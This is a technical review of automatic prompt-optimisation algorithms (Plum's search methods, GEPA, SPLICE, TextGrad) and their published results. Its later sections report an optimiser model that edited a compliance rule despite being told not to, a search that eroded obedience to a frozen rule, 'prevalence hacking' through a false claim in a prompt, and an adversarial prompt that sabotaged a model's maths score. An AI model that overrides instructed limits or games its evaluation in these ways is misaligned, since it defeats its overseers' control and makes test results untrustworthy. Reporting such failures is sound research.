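If the toy search tests all four neighbours in every round, it goes from "Read … answer" (60) to "Study … answer" (65), and then has to step down to "Study … settle" (63). Without the list, it would return to 65 and alternate between the two prompts until it stopped. The list blocks that return, so the search moves to the best permitted neighbour, "Check … settle" (64), and then to "Check … decide" (71). Hill climbing with the same four candidates per round always ends at 65.

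The pseudocode above is the standard form of the algorithm. Plum's printed version updates the best prompt seen but not the prompt it edits. An exact copy would test only neighbours of the starting prompt, and in the toy problem it could not get past 65. The omission is probably a slip, since a tabu list is meant to help a search move away from where it has been. An implementation based on the paper needs the missing line.

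In Plum, the list holds five prompts and bars only exact matches. This works in a problem with nine prompts, but real instructions have many near-duplicates. If the list contains "Read the passage carefully", the search may still test "Carefully read the passage" and "Read the passage with care". It can spend many rounds testing paraphrases that the model treats alike. A stricter rule could bar any prompt that shares most of its words with a recent one, but it might also exclude a small change that matters.

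A tabu list of five also allows longer cycles, because each prompt drops off after five more are added. Since tabu search accepts any drop in score, a round of ten bad candidates can move it from a prompt that scores 70% to one that scores 40%. It saves the better prompt, but it may reach its patience limit and stop before its score recovers.

Plum scores each candidate before checking it against the list of barred prompts, so it scores some prompts only to discard them. An evaluator can avoid this by checking the list first. Saving every prompt's score also avoids unnecessary scoring in any of these algorithms, provided that scoring a prompt again would give the same result.

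### Genetic algorithms

Hill climbing, annealing and tabu search each edit one current prompt. Once they have moved on from a prompt, they can return to it only by making the right edits again. A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of prompts and can build on any of them. Plum has two versions, and the simpler one uses only mutation, which here means an ordinary edit:

```
population = [starting prompt]
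repeat for up to 50 rounds:
    draw 3 prompts at random from population
    parent = highest-scoring of the 3
    make 10 candidates by editing parent, and score them
    add the best candidate to population
    stop if patience has run out
return the best prompt seen
```

The search picks the parent with a draw called a "tournament", and a larger tournament favours high scores more strongly. In a population of ten, where a draw can include the same prompt more than once, a tournament of three selects the best prompt 27% of the time and the worst 0.1% of the time. A tournament of five selects the best 41% of the time and the worst almost never. Plum's experiments used three, but the example commands from Pan and colleagues use five, so running those commands gives a greedier search than the paper's.

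In the toy problem, suppose that round 1 again finds "Study … answer" (65). The population now contains that prompt and "Read … answer" (60). Hill climbing would have dropped the 60-point prompt, but here it can become the parent if all three draws pick it, which happens one time in eight. Its candidates may then include "Read … decide" (62), which can join the population even though it scores less than 65. The 71-point prompt is one edit away from "Read … decide".

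Plum gives a population size of ten, but its pseudocode for this version never removes a prompt, so the population would reach 51 after 50 rounds. To keep the population at ten, an evaluator has to add a removal rule, usually one that drops the lowest-scoring prompts.

The other version adds crossover, which joins the beginning of one prompt to the end of another:

```
population = 10 copies of the starting prompt
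repeat for up to 50 rounds:
    repeat for each new child:
        parent 1 = better of 2 prompts drawn at random
        parent 2 = better of 2 prompts drawn at random
        child = beginning of parent 1 + end of parent 2
        if child is new, score it and add it to population
    keep the 10 best prompts
    for each prompt in population, with probability 0.5:
        make an edited copy, score it and add it to population
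    keep the 10 best prompts
    stop if patience has run out
return the best prompt seen
```

In round 1 all the parents are identical, so crossover can only reproduce the starting prompt, and any variety has to come from mutation. The ten copies also crowd out weaker prompts. In the toy problem, a mutation to "Read … settle" (57) would disappear at once, because ten prompts scoring 60 already fill the population.

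Suppose the population after round 1 contains "Study … answer" (score 65), "Read … decide" (62), "Check … answer" (61) and seven copies of the starting prompt. Crossover can join "Check the passage and" from the 61-point prompt to "decide the question with yes or no" from the 62-point one. The child scores 71, although neither parent scored much higher than the starting prompt.

This is why crossover is attractive, but its odds in this example are poor. The right prompt has to win each tournament, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.17. If the program cuts at a random word position, the cut falls between the two verbs one time in three. A given child therefore has less than a 1% chance of being the 71-point prompt, whereas a single mutation of "Read … decide" produces it one time in four. Crossover helps more when two prompts each contain several improvements in different places, because the search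 would otherwise need many separate edits to reproduce them all.

Cutting and joining can also damage an instruction. Suppose one parent is "Answer the question and read the passage with yes or no" and the other is the original instruction. Joining the first four words of the first parent to everything after the fourth word of the second produces "Answer the question and answer the question with yes or no", which omits the instruction to read the passage. Crossover works best when all the prompts keep their parts in the same order, for example with the task description first and the answer format last.

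Shriyan, Srinivasan and colleagues warn in *SwarmPrompt* that genetic algorithms can also settle on a local optimum too early when the population loses its diversity. If nine of ten prompts are paraphrases of the same instruction, the algorithm is little better than hill climbing from that instruction. An evaluator can add variety by starting with several serious prompts that take different approaches, as Xu and colleagues did with handwritten prompts in GPS.

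With the same patience setting, Plum's crossover version stops sooner than hill climbing. The crossover pseudocode checks for improvement twice per round, once after crossover and once after mutation, and each failure uses up one unit of patience. With a patience of 7, it stops after four rounds without progress, while hill climbing would continue for eight. Comparing the two at equal settings would therefore give the crossover version fewer rounds to recover.

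### Harmony search

Harmony search can combine pieces of more than two prompts. Its inventors had jazz improvisation in mind. As Brownlee, in *Harmony Search*, explains, each musician stands for one attribute of a solution, and the players adjust their notes until the whole sounds good. In Plum the attributes are five segments of a prompt, and the "memory" holds the ten best prompts found so far:

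```
memory = [starting prompt]
repeat for up to 50 rounds:
    build each of 10 candidates as follows:
        for j = 1 to 5:
            pick a prompt at random from memory
            segment = the j-th fifth of that prompt
            with probability 0.4:
                with probability 0.5, paraphrase segment
                otherwise leave it unchanged
            otherwise:
                apply any of the four GrIPS edits to segment
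        join the 5 segments
    score the candidates
    memory = the 10 best prompts from memory and candidates
    stop if patience has run out
return the best prompt seen
```

The eleven-word instruction divides into these fifths:

Read the passage | and answer | the question | with yes | or no

A candidate might take "Check the passage" from one stored prompt, "and decide" from another and the remaining segments from a third. The worst prompt in memory is as likely to supply a segment as the best one, because harmony search, unlike a genetic algorithm, doesn't use a tournament to choose prompts.

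Plum calls the probability of 0.4 the "harmony memory considering rate" and the probability of 0.5 the "pitch adjusting rate". Together they leave a segment unchanged 20% of the time, paraphrase it 20% of the time and allow any edit 60% of the time. On average, a candidate therefore has one unchanged segment, one paraphrased segment and three open to any edit. If the program chooses evenly among deletion, swapping, paraphrasing and adding, more than half of all candidates will involve at least one deletion. Harmony search therefore changes much more of the prompt at each step than Plum's other algorithms, which usually make one or two edits to the whole prompt.

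Steps this large can destroy what the memory has preserved. Suppose the toy memory contains "Read … answer" (60), "Study … answer" (65), "Check … answer" (61) and "Read … decide" (62), and any edit to a segment with a verb replaces the verb with one of its two alternatives. A candidate has a 12.3% chance of being "Check … decide". Picking one of the nine possible prompts at random would find it 11.1% of the time, so the memory barely helps. Real segments usually keep some of their words after an edit, so less is lost, but the example shows why the rates need testing.

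In Plum's tests of these settings on GPT-2 large, the search did best with a moderate memory rate and memory size. A low memory rate made candidates too random, and a high one made them too similar to the stored prompts. A small memory made the search greedy, while a large one kept weaker prompts and slowed the search. Raising the pitch adjusting rate above 0.4 made little difference. More segments gave better results, but Plum stopped at five because the shortest instruction in its data had only five segments.

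Plum also starts differently from classical harmony search, which fills its memory with random solutions and so has variety from the first round. Plum begins with a single prompt, so in round 1 all five segments come from the same text and only the edits can produce anything new. The classical algorithm can also set an attribute to a random value from its whole permitted range. Plum has no equivalent for text and edits an existing segment instead, so its harmony search has no more sources of new text than hill climbing does.

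Joining segments can repeat or lose a phrase, as crossover can, and four joins create more chances for this to happen. When stored prompts differ in length, segments from the same position may also serve different purposes. The second fifth of a short prompt may contain the question, while the second fifth of a long one is still part of the description of the passage.

Swarm methods also keep several prompts at once. Shriyan and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt to resemble the best ones found so far, following rules from particle swarm and grey wolf optimisation.

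### What the convergence guarantees cover

Some of these algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee of finding a global optimum, the best prompt in the whole reachable set. Hill climbing has no such guarantee, as the toy problem shows. The best-known result concerns simulated annealing. If the temperature falls slowly enough, the probability that the search is at a global optimum approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows without limit. A schedule that is slow enough is

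T(i) = c / ln(i + 1)

where c is at least as large as the deepest drop that the search must accept to escape from any local optimum. In the toy problem the search has to go from 65 down to 63 before it can climb to 71, so c = 2 is enough.

This schedule cools far more slowly than Plum's. With c = 2, the temperature takes about 55,000 rounds to reach 0.18, which Plum's schedule reaches in round 20. With c = 10, it takes about 5 × 10²³ rounds. For a real prompt, the evaluator doesn't know how large c has to be.

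Fast cooling removes the guarantee because the chance of leaving a local optimum soon becomes tiny. If a search with Plum's schedule is at a local optimum after round 20 and every escape begins with a two-point loss, the chance that it will accept that loss is less than two in a million, however long it runs. The proof also covers only the classical version, which tests one random neighbour at a time and gets the same score whenever it measures the same prompt. Plum's version picks the best of ten neighbours, and a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

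The claim for genetic algorithms is weaker. Plum states that the mutation-only version can find the global optimum with enough rounds. Mutations can in principle lead to any prompt in the reachable set, but this puts no useful limit on how long the search will take. Picking prompts from that set at random would also find the best one eventually.

Testing every reachable prompt is the only practical way to be certain of finding the best one, and it is feasible only when the set is small. Testing the nine toy prompts on 100 tasks each would take 900 model calls. GrIPS can make 7,888 prompts from the same instruction, with three fixed paraphrases per phrase, and testing them on 20 tasks each would take about 158,000 calls. That is roughly 16 times the largest search that Plum's example settings allow. Some evaluators could run that many calls for one short instruction, but none could test every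 variation of a full page.

Even complete certainty would apply only to the reachable set and the score set.

### Choosing an algorithm

Measured differences among Plum's algorithms are mostly small, so an evaluator can choose one based on budget and the structure of the prompt. Hill climbing with several restarts is a sensible first choice because it has the fewest settings and its failures are easy to interpret. If the restarts end at prompts with clearly different scores, the search is probably getting stuck at local optima, and a method that can accept a lower-scoring prompt or keep a population of prompts may do better.

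| Algorithm | What the search keeps | Main settings in Plum | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | The current prompt | 10 candidates per round, patience of 7 | For a first search or a small budget, with restarts |
| Simulated annealing | The current prompt and the temperature; the evaluator should add the best prompt seen | T(i) = 10 exp(−i/5) | When hill climbing gets stuck or many candidates tie, and the scale of the scores is known |
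| Tabu search | The current prompt, the best prompt and a list of recent ones | List of 5, exact matches only | When the neighbourhood is small and the search keeps returning to the same prompts |
| Genetic algorithm, mutation only | A population of prompts | Population of 10, tournaments of 3 | When the evaluator has several different starting prompts |
| Genetic algorithm with crossover | A population of prompts | Population of 10, tournaments of 2, mutation probability of 0.5 | When good prompts differ in separate parts and the budget allows more rounds |
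| Harmony search | A memory of the best prompts | Memory of 10, 5 segments, rates of 0.4 and 0.5 | When a long prompt has parts in a fixed order that can change independently |

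## Using a language model to write the new prompts

The algorithms in *Plum* can only delete, rearrange or reword what the starting prompt already contains. Most prompt searches now use a language model, called the optimiser model, to write the next candidate. The rest of the search changes very little. In the basic loop that Chacón Sartori and colleagues describe, a model call replaces the one line that changes the current solution, while the lines that score the result, accept or reject it and store the best one stay the same.

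A search can reach far more prompts when a language model writes them. In a single step, an optimiser model can turn "Read the passage and answer the question with yes or no" into "Find the sentence that bears on the question, explain what it implies, then answer yes or no", which GrIPS could not do. Although the optimiser model could in principle write any text, it mostly writes fluent instructions of a familiar kind, and would almost never produce a string of unrelated words like AutoPrompt's film-review prompt.

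A model call also needs more supervision than a phrase swap. The reply may be malformed, so the program has to check it, and repair or reject it if necessary, before testing it on the target model. The optimiser model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must include any relevant history, such as earlier scores, in each request and shorten that history when it no longer fits.

### From APE to EvoPrompt

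In 2022, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced APE, in which a language model receives some of a task's inputs and outputs and suggests instructions that could have produced them. APE then scores the suggestions and keeps the best. The following year, Yang, Wang and colleagues turned this into a repeated search with OPRO, in which the model receives earlier prompts with their scores at each step and tries to write a better one.

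EvoPrompt, which Guo, Wang and colleagues also introduced in 2023, kept the genetic algorithm but turned mutation and crossover into written requests to a language model. A mutation request might be "Reword this instruction and make it clearer", and a crossover request might be "Combine the best parts of these two instructions into one". Cutting and joining two prompts can lose part of the instruction, but a language model can merge them by meaning.

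Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) use the same idea with newer models in *SAGE*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1. In each round, their genetic algorithm makes one candidate by crossover and two by mutation. For crossover, Claude receives both parent prompts and a summary of the errors each one led to, and has to write a child prompt that combines their strengths and fixes their shared errors. The search then accepts or rejects candidates by the same rule as hill climbing.

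### How GEPA works

The best-known current method is GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto". Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (*GEPA*, 2025) designed it for systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. Earlier searches reduced each test of a prompt to a score. GEPA also gives the optimiser model the text that the test produced, including a trace of the system's inputs, reasoning and outputs, and any comments from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message.

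GEPA uses two sets of examples. The optimiser model works from the feedback examples, while the score set only decides which prompts survive. For a system with one prompt, the search runs like this:

```
pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on the whole score set
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = a prompt drawn from the Pareto set
    run parent on 3 feedback examples
    child = optimiser model's revision of parent, based on
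            the traces, scores and comments from those runs
    run child on the same 3 examples
    if child's average is higher than parent's:
        add child to pool, and score it on the whole score set
return the prompt in pool with the highest average on the score set
```

If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn, one per round.

The three-example test reduces the number of runs spent on bad candidates. With a score set of 300 examples, a candidate that fails the test uses six runs of the system, and one that passes uses 306. But three examples give little information about a prompt. Suppose the parent solves 60% of tasks and the results of the two prompts are independent. A child that solves 70% would pass 44% of the time, and a child no better than its parent would pass 34% of the time. The test therefore mainly removes prompts that are clearly worse, and the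 score set is needed to distinguish between the others.

The Pareto set determines which prompts GEPA can revise. A prompt qualifies if it has the highest score, or ties for it, on at least one example in the score set. GEPA then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Here are three invented prompts on four examples, with 1 for a correct answer:

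| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

A dominates B, so GEPA no longer considers B as a parent. A is best on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter of the time. Hill climbing would never return to C, even though C is the only prompt that solves example 4 and may contain a method that A lacks.

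Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B. The average gain was 12.4 points with the Pareto set, 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt, and 5.1 when it kept the best four. But Zhu and colleagues found little difference between search strategies. They compared their genetic algorithm with a simpler search that always revises the best prompt, and with SAGE, in which several AI agents first write and run code to analyse the errors. All three methods raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points on three tasks. Their scores on each task were within 1.8 points of each other, and each method scored highest on one task.

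GEPA also has an optional form of crossover, called Merge, for systems with several prompts. If different prompts have improved in two descendants of the same system, Merge builds a system with the improved version of each. It exchanges whole prompts, so it can't cut an instruction in half. Merge raised the average by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B, mostly because of a ten-point drop on one task.

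### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two main rivals on six tasks. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that proposes instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, which changes the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. It needs access to the weights, so they ran it only on Qwen3 8B. These are the scores on held-out test sets, for GEPA without Merge:

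| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (finding evidence to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
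| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, though GRPO did better on AIME-2025. Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. But that prompt could be identified as the best only after the search ended, and GEPA's full budget on IFBench was 3,593 runs. Counting full budgets, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO, depending on the task. IFBench is also a weak example of efficient learning,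 since GEPA gained less than two points on it and GRPO finished below the starting score.

The paper's headline claim that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by "over 10%" holds only for individual tasks. On average, GEPA led by 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, on roughly equal budgets. The largest single margin was 12 points, on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 lost 7 points and GEPA gained 5. That test has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one five times.

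Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 achieved when it optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. The prompts must therefore have contained information about the tasks that a different model could use, not only wording that suited Qwen3 8B.

Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to find a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. The most effective prompt added a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction about the answer format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its replies with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so the low score barely measured its mathematical ability.

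### SPLICE and frozen sections

GEPA may rewrite any part of a prompt. This can be a problem when some parts should stay fixed, such as the answer format or a safety rule. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, divide the prompt into named blocks, for instance a role, an objective, an approach, examples and an output format, and mark each as editable or frozen. A candidate is then a choice of text for each block, together with an order for the blocks. If Vᵢ is the set of texts allowed for block i and Π is the set of allowed orders, the number of possible prompts is

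|Π| × |V₁| × |V₂| × … × |Vₘ|

A frozen block has only one allowed text, so it multiplies the total by 1, and no sequence of edits can change it.

In each round, SPLICE runs its current prompts on a batch of training examples. A critic model lists what went wrong and what went right for each editable block, and summarises what to move away from, move towards and preserve. The optimiser model uses this criticism, the five most recent summaries and the improvement that followed each one to write several revisions of each prompt. SPLICE scores the revisions on separate examples and keeps the best of the old and new prompts. It can reserve places for prompts with a different parent, so that one family doesn't take over. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, a search with no reserved places stayed at about 21% for all 13 rounds, while every search with at least one reserved place passed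 92% by round 4. The reserved places mattered much less on other tasks.

SPLICE can also subtract a penalty for making the prompt longer than the starting prompt, but Acharya and colleagues set the penalty to zero in every run they report.

SPLICE beat the best earlier method on four of seven benchmarks and came within half a point of it on the other three. Its largest lead was on AIME-2025, where GPT-4.1 Mini scored 64.4% with SPLICE's prompt and 59.3% with GEPA's, a difference of about one and a half problems out of 30. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, which give no range across repeated runs, so the smaller leads may be due to chance.

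In a separate experiment, Acharya and colleagues tested whether freezing a rule protects it. They added several rules to a prompt for rating the sentiment of film reviews. One required the model to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie", which made it lose marks on about a quarter of the examples. When the search could edit this rule, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but a score that also counted obedience to the rules fell by about 17. Telling the optimiser model not to edit the rules did not protect this one. Freezing the rule kept its wording intact, but obedience fell from 96.5% with the starting prompt to 66.8% because the search had changed the text around it. An evaluator who freezes the task description should therefore still check that the target model is doing the intended task.

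### Do "textual gradients" behave like gradients?

Some methods treat written criticism as a substitute for the gradient that text doesn't have. These "textual gradient" methods, such as TextGrad, make three requests in a row. The first gives the optimiser model a question, the target model's answer and the correct answer, and asks how the answer should change. The second asks how the prompt should change to produce that better answer, and the third asks for a new prompt that makes the change. The first two requests imitate the chain rule from calculus:

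∂L/∂p = (∂ŷ/∂p) · (∂L/∂ŷ)

where L is the loss, ŷ is the model's answer and p is the prompt. The third request imitates a step of gradient descent.

If feedback written by a language model worked like a gradient, wrong training answers would make the prompt less accurate. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars and arithmetic with invented operators. When they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, they found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. Even after ten passes through the training examples, the search did not fit the prompt to the wrong answers. With correct answers, scores on the training examples were about the same after ten passes as after one, whereas ordinary gradient training would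 have kept improving them.

The chain of three requests also added little over a single request for a better prompt, except on the logic puzzles, where the chain did better if the search accepted every new prompt without testing it.

These tests could have missed small effects. For searches that accepted every new prompt, Melcer and colleagues ran 30 trials per setting, which gave them a 79% chance of detecting a large drop in accuracy. For searches that tested each candidate first, they ran only five, which gave them a 12% chance. They also used only one model. They note that OPRO kept improving for many rounds with older models, and suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt.

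Melcer and colleagues think that the gains come mostly from general advice, such as to reason step by step, to keep the answer short enough to fit the length limit, or to avoid answering "unknown". An optimiser model can work out such advice from a few failed attempts, even if the answers marked as correct are wrong. Asking for a "better" prompt without showing any examples raised scores on the science and arithmetic questions, though feedback worked better on arithmetic and the puzzles. Asking only for a paraphrase did not help on any task, which is a concern for searches like GrIPS that rely on paraphrasing for new wording.

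One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles succeeded because of a false statement. It told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers, although "unknown" is sometimes correct, and that it should never settle for "unknown" too early. The claim arose when a critic model marked a puzzle wrongly and the optimiser model turned that mistake into a rule. The rule raised accuracy because the target model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", meaning that the prompt exploits how common each answer is in the test.

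Finding such prompts also depended partly on luck. In a follow-up on the same puzzles, testing one new prompt per round and rejecting it if it was worse did not significantly beat accepting every prompt, but testing five per round did. The benefit in this case came mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt.

### What the evaluator gains and what it costs

An optimiser model needs far fewer candidates than random edits do. GEPA called its optimiser model between 17 and 92 times per task, while the example settings for *Plum* allow 500 candidates. The saving in calls to the target model is smaller, because GEPA scores each surviving prompt on a large set. Its HotpotQA system makes four model calls per run, so the budget of 6,871 runs comes to about 27,000 calls, more than the 10,000 of a full *Plum* search. GEPA used most of these runs on the score set, and Agrawal and colleagues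 suggest a smaller one. GEPA still cost only $86 for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini.

The main drawback is that the evaluator no longer knows where the prompt's content came from. GEPA tells its optimiser model to look for "niche and domain specific factual information" in the feedback and include it. One of its HotpotQA prompts contains three training questions with their answers, including the nickname of a racing driver. SPLICE's prompt for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, states that cars have four wheels and that a dozen is 12.

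The information can also come from outside the examples. In a test of writing programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip, Agrawal and colleagues used compiler errors to look up passages in technical manuals and added those passages to the feedback. A single prompt from this search raised GPT-4o's score from 4.3% to 26.9%. GPT-4o wrote the better programs, but the prompt gave it chip-specific instructions that the model might not have been able to supply itself.

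The score may also depend on which optimiser model the evaluator chooses. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) notes that the model writing the feedback is typically stronger than the target model. When Acharya and colleagues varied the size of the optimiser model on a sentiment test, accuracy rose from about 45% with the smallest to about 55% with the largest. Sampling up to 15 candidates from a small optimiser model did not make up the difference. An evaluator comparing two target models should therefore use the same optimiser model for both, or let each model write its own prompts and report that choice.

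Using the target model as its own optimiser keeps a stronger model's knowledge out of the prompts, and GEPA's results with Qwen3 8B show that even a small model can improve its own prompts. The feedback can still reveal answers, so the evaluator may want to leave correct answers out of it. When Melcer and colleagues did this, accuracy fell significantly only on the logic puzzles, and only when the search accepted every new prompt without testing it.

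## How much the searches have improved scores

Published gains from prompt search range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Most of that variation comes from the target model, the task and the quality of the starting prompt. The choice of algorithm usually changes the score by only a few points, and many of the tests were too small to measure its effect.

### Plum's comparison of the algorithms

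The experiments in *Plum* appear to be the only direct comparison of its six algorithms on the same prompts and edits. Pan and colleagues used eight tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a question is grammatical or which of two texts is less toxic. Every search began with the task-agnostic prompt. The target models were small and weak even in 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

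| Method | GPT-3 babbage, no call limit | Calls used | GPT-3 babbage, limit of 8,000 calls | GPT-2 large | Phi-2 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrIPS | 54.4 | 7,740 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 51.2 |
| BDPL | 57.4 | 10,000 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| Hill climbing | 56.3 | 10,588 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 51.7 |
| Simulated annealing | 54.9 | 13,900 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 52.3 |
| Genetic, mutation only | 56.0 | 10,098 | 55.6 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
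| Genetic, with crossover | 56.6 | 13,367 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 52.1 |
| Tabu search | 54.6 | 1,752 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Harmony search | 59.6 | 5,494 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 51.5 |

Harmony search came first on three of the four models. On babbage, it beat the next best of Plum's algorithms by 3 points without a call limit and by 2 points with one, and the standard deviation of its score between runs was about 0.8 points. Its lead was much smaller on GPT-2 large and Phi-2, where APO, an early "textual gradient" method, came within 0.4 and 0.2 points of it. On TinyLlama, harmony search came fifth of the six.

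### Why these results are weak evidence

All the scores are close to the 50% that guessing would get, and always giving each task's most common answer might have matched the best of them. That baseline scored 59.8% on the main test sets that Prasad and colleagues used to test GrIPS on the same eight tasks. They could not fully balance the test sets for four of the tasks, because more than 90% of the available examples in each have the same answer. The baseline would score closer to 50% on smaller, better balanced sets. Pan and colleagues don't report it, so it is unclear whether harmony search beat it.

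They also leave out the score of the starting prompt. Prasad and colleagues found that babbage scored 52.4% with it and 54.4% after a GrIPS search. The score after the search matches Plum's GrIPS result to two decimal places, so the test sets may well be the same. If they are, harmony search gained about 7 points and hill climbing about 4. But Prasad and colleagues also tried an ordinary description of each task, which gave babbage 55.4% before any search. That is higher than annealing or tabu search scored when starting from the vague prompt with no call limit, and within a point of hill climbing's score.

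The two babbage columns show how noisy the results are. Annealing scored 2 points higher with the smaller call budget, and three other algorithms also scored slightly higher. Chance could explain most of these differences, though a longer search can also overfit, and Plum's version of annealing can lose its best prompt. Tabu search used only 1,752 calls when it had no limit, so a limit of 8,000 should hardly have affected it, yet its score still changed by 0.3 points.

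The call counts are also hard to compare. Pan and colleagues list a "batch size" of 4 for GrIPS and 20 for their own algorithms. This is probably the number of examples sent in each request, because ten rounds of GrIPS with only four scoring examples per candidate would use far fewer than 7,740 calls, even across all eight tasks. If so, GrIPS needed about 31,000 answers from the model and tabu search about 35,000. Pan and colleagues recommend tabu search for small budgets because it matched GrIPS with a quarter of the calls, but the saving would then come only from putting more examples in each call. A search can also have a low call count because it stopped early after failing to find improvements.

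In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues searched for better worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, using a language model to add text to the prompts. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.7%. They measured this on the training set to save money, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. Harmony search lost its advantage in this experiment. With GPT-3.5, the mutation-only genetic algorithm equalled or beat it on all six tasks, and led by 78% to 73% on StrategyQA.

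### Does clever search beat simple search?

A complicated algorithm is worth using only if it beats a simple one with the same number of model calls. *Plum* does not include a random search for comparison, but most other researchers who tested simple methods found that they did about as well as complicated ones.

Prasad and colleagues reached 57.8% with hill climbing and 57.5% with annealing on babbage, which was not a significant difference. Keeping five prompts at a time instead of one raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 53.7% to 56.5%, but it also took about five times as many calls, which may explain the improvement.

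They also tried drawing worked examples at random and keeping the set that scored best, with the same maximum number of calls as GrIPS. This beat GrIPS by 2.3 points on GPT-2 XL but lost by about 1.5 points on babbage and curie, two OpenAI models trained to follow instructions. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, found that a random search over examples beat the best methods then available for optimising instructions. Both comparisons changed what could be edited as well as the search algorithm. They suggest that whether the search edits the instruction or the examples can matter more than which algorithm it uses.

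Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, compared two search methods using the same types of edit. A random walk applied one randomly chosen edit after another and saved the best prompt it found. Beam search tried every type of edit and kept the two best prompts at each step. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and answered the questions. On the examples that guided the search, beam search did better on reasoning (80% against 60%) and summarising (60% against 40%), and tied on the other three tasks. On new examples, the two methods tied on all five tasks.

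That tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because each test set had only ten examples and the starting prompt already scored 100% on three of the test sets. It does show how easily a lead on the examples used in the search can disappear. The search used only five examples per task, so beam search's lead was one answer on each of the two tasks.

The three searches that Zhu and colleagues compared had larger test sets, of 168 to 441 tasks. The simplest asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three revisions of the best prompt in each of ten rounds, and the other two used the same optimiser model and the same numbers of rounds and candidates:

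| Method | Writing financial formulas as code | Labelling financial terms | AppWorld (operating simulated apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| GEPA | 71.5% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Revising the best prompt | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| SAGE, with agents that analyse errors | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

SAGE's one-point lead on the formulas is two questions out of 200, and the genetic algorithm beat it on AppWorld by about one task. All three methods did much better than GEPA, but Zhu and colleagues confirm using Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for their own searches, so part of that gap may come from the optimiser model. Even in their simple search, each request to Claude included a summary of the current prompt's errors, which may have helped more than any rule for choosing between candidates.

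Changing the optimiser model can change which of two optimisers scores higher. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes ReAPO, a fairly simple optimiser that uses a single kind of AI agent with tools. On the privacy test PUPA, ReAPO did worse than GEPA when GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the prompts. With GPT-5 as the optimiser model, ReAPO scored 93.1% and GEPA 91.1%. ReAPO scored 93.3% with Claude Opus 4.6.

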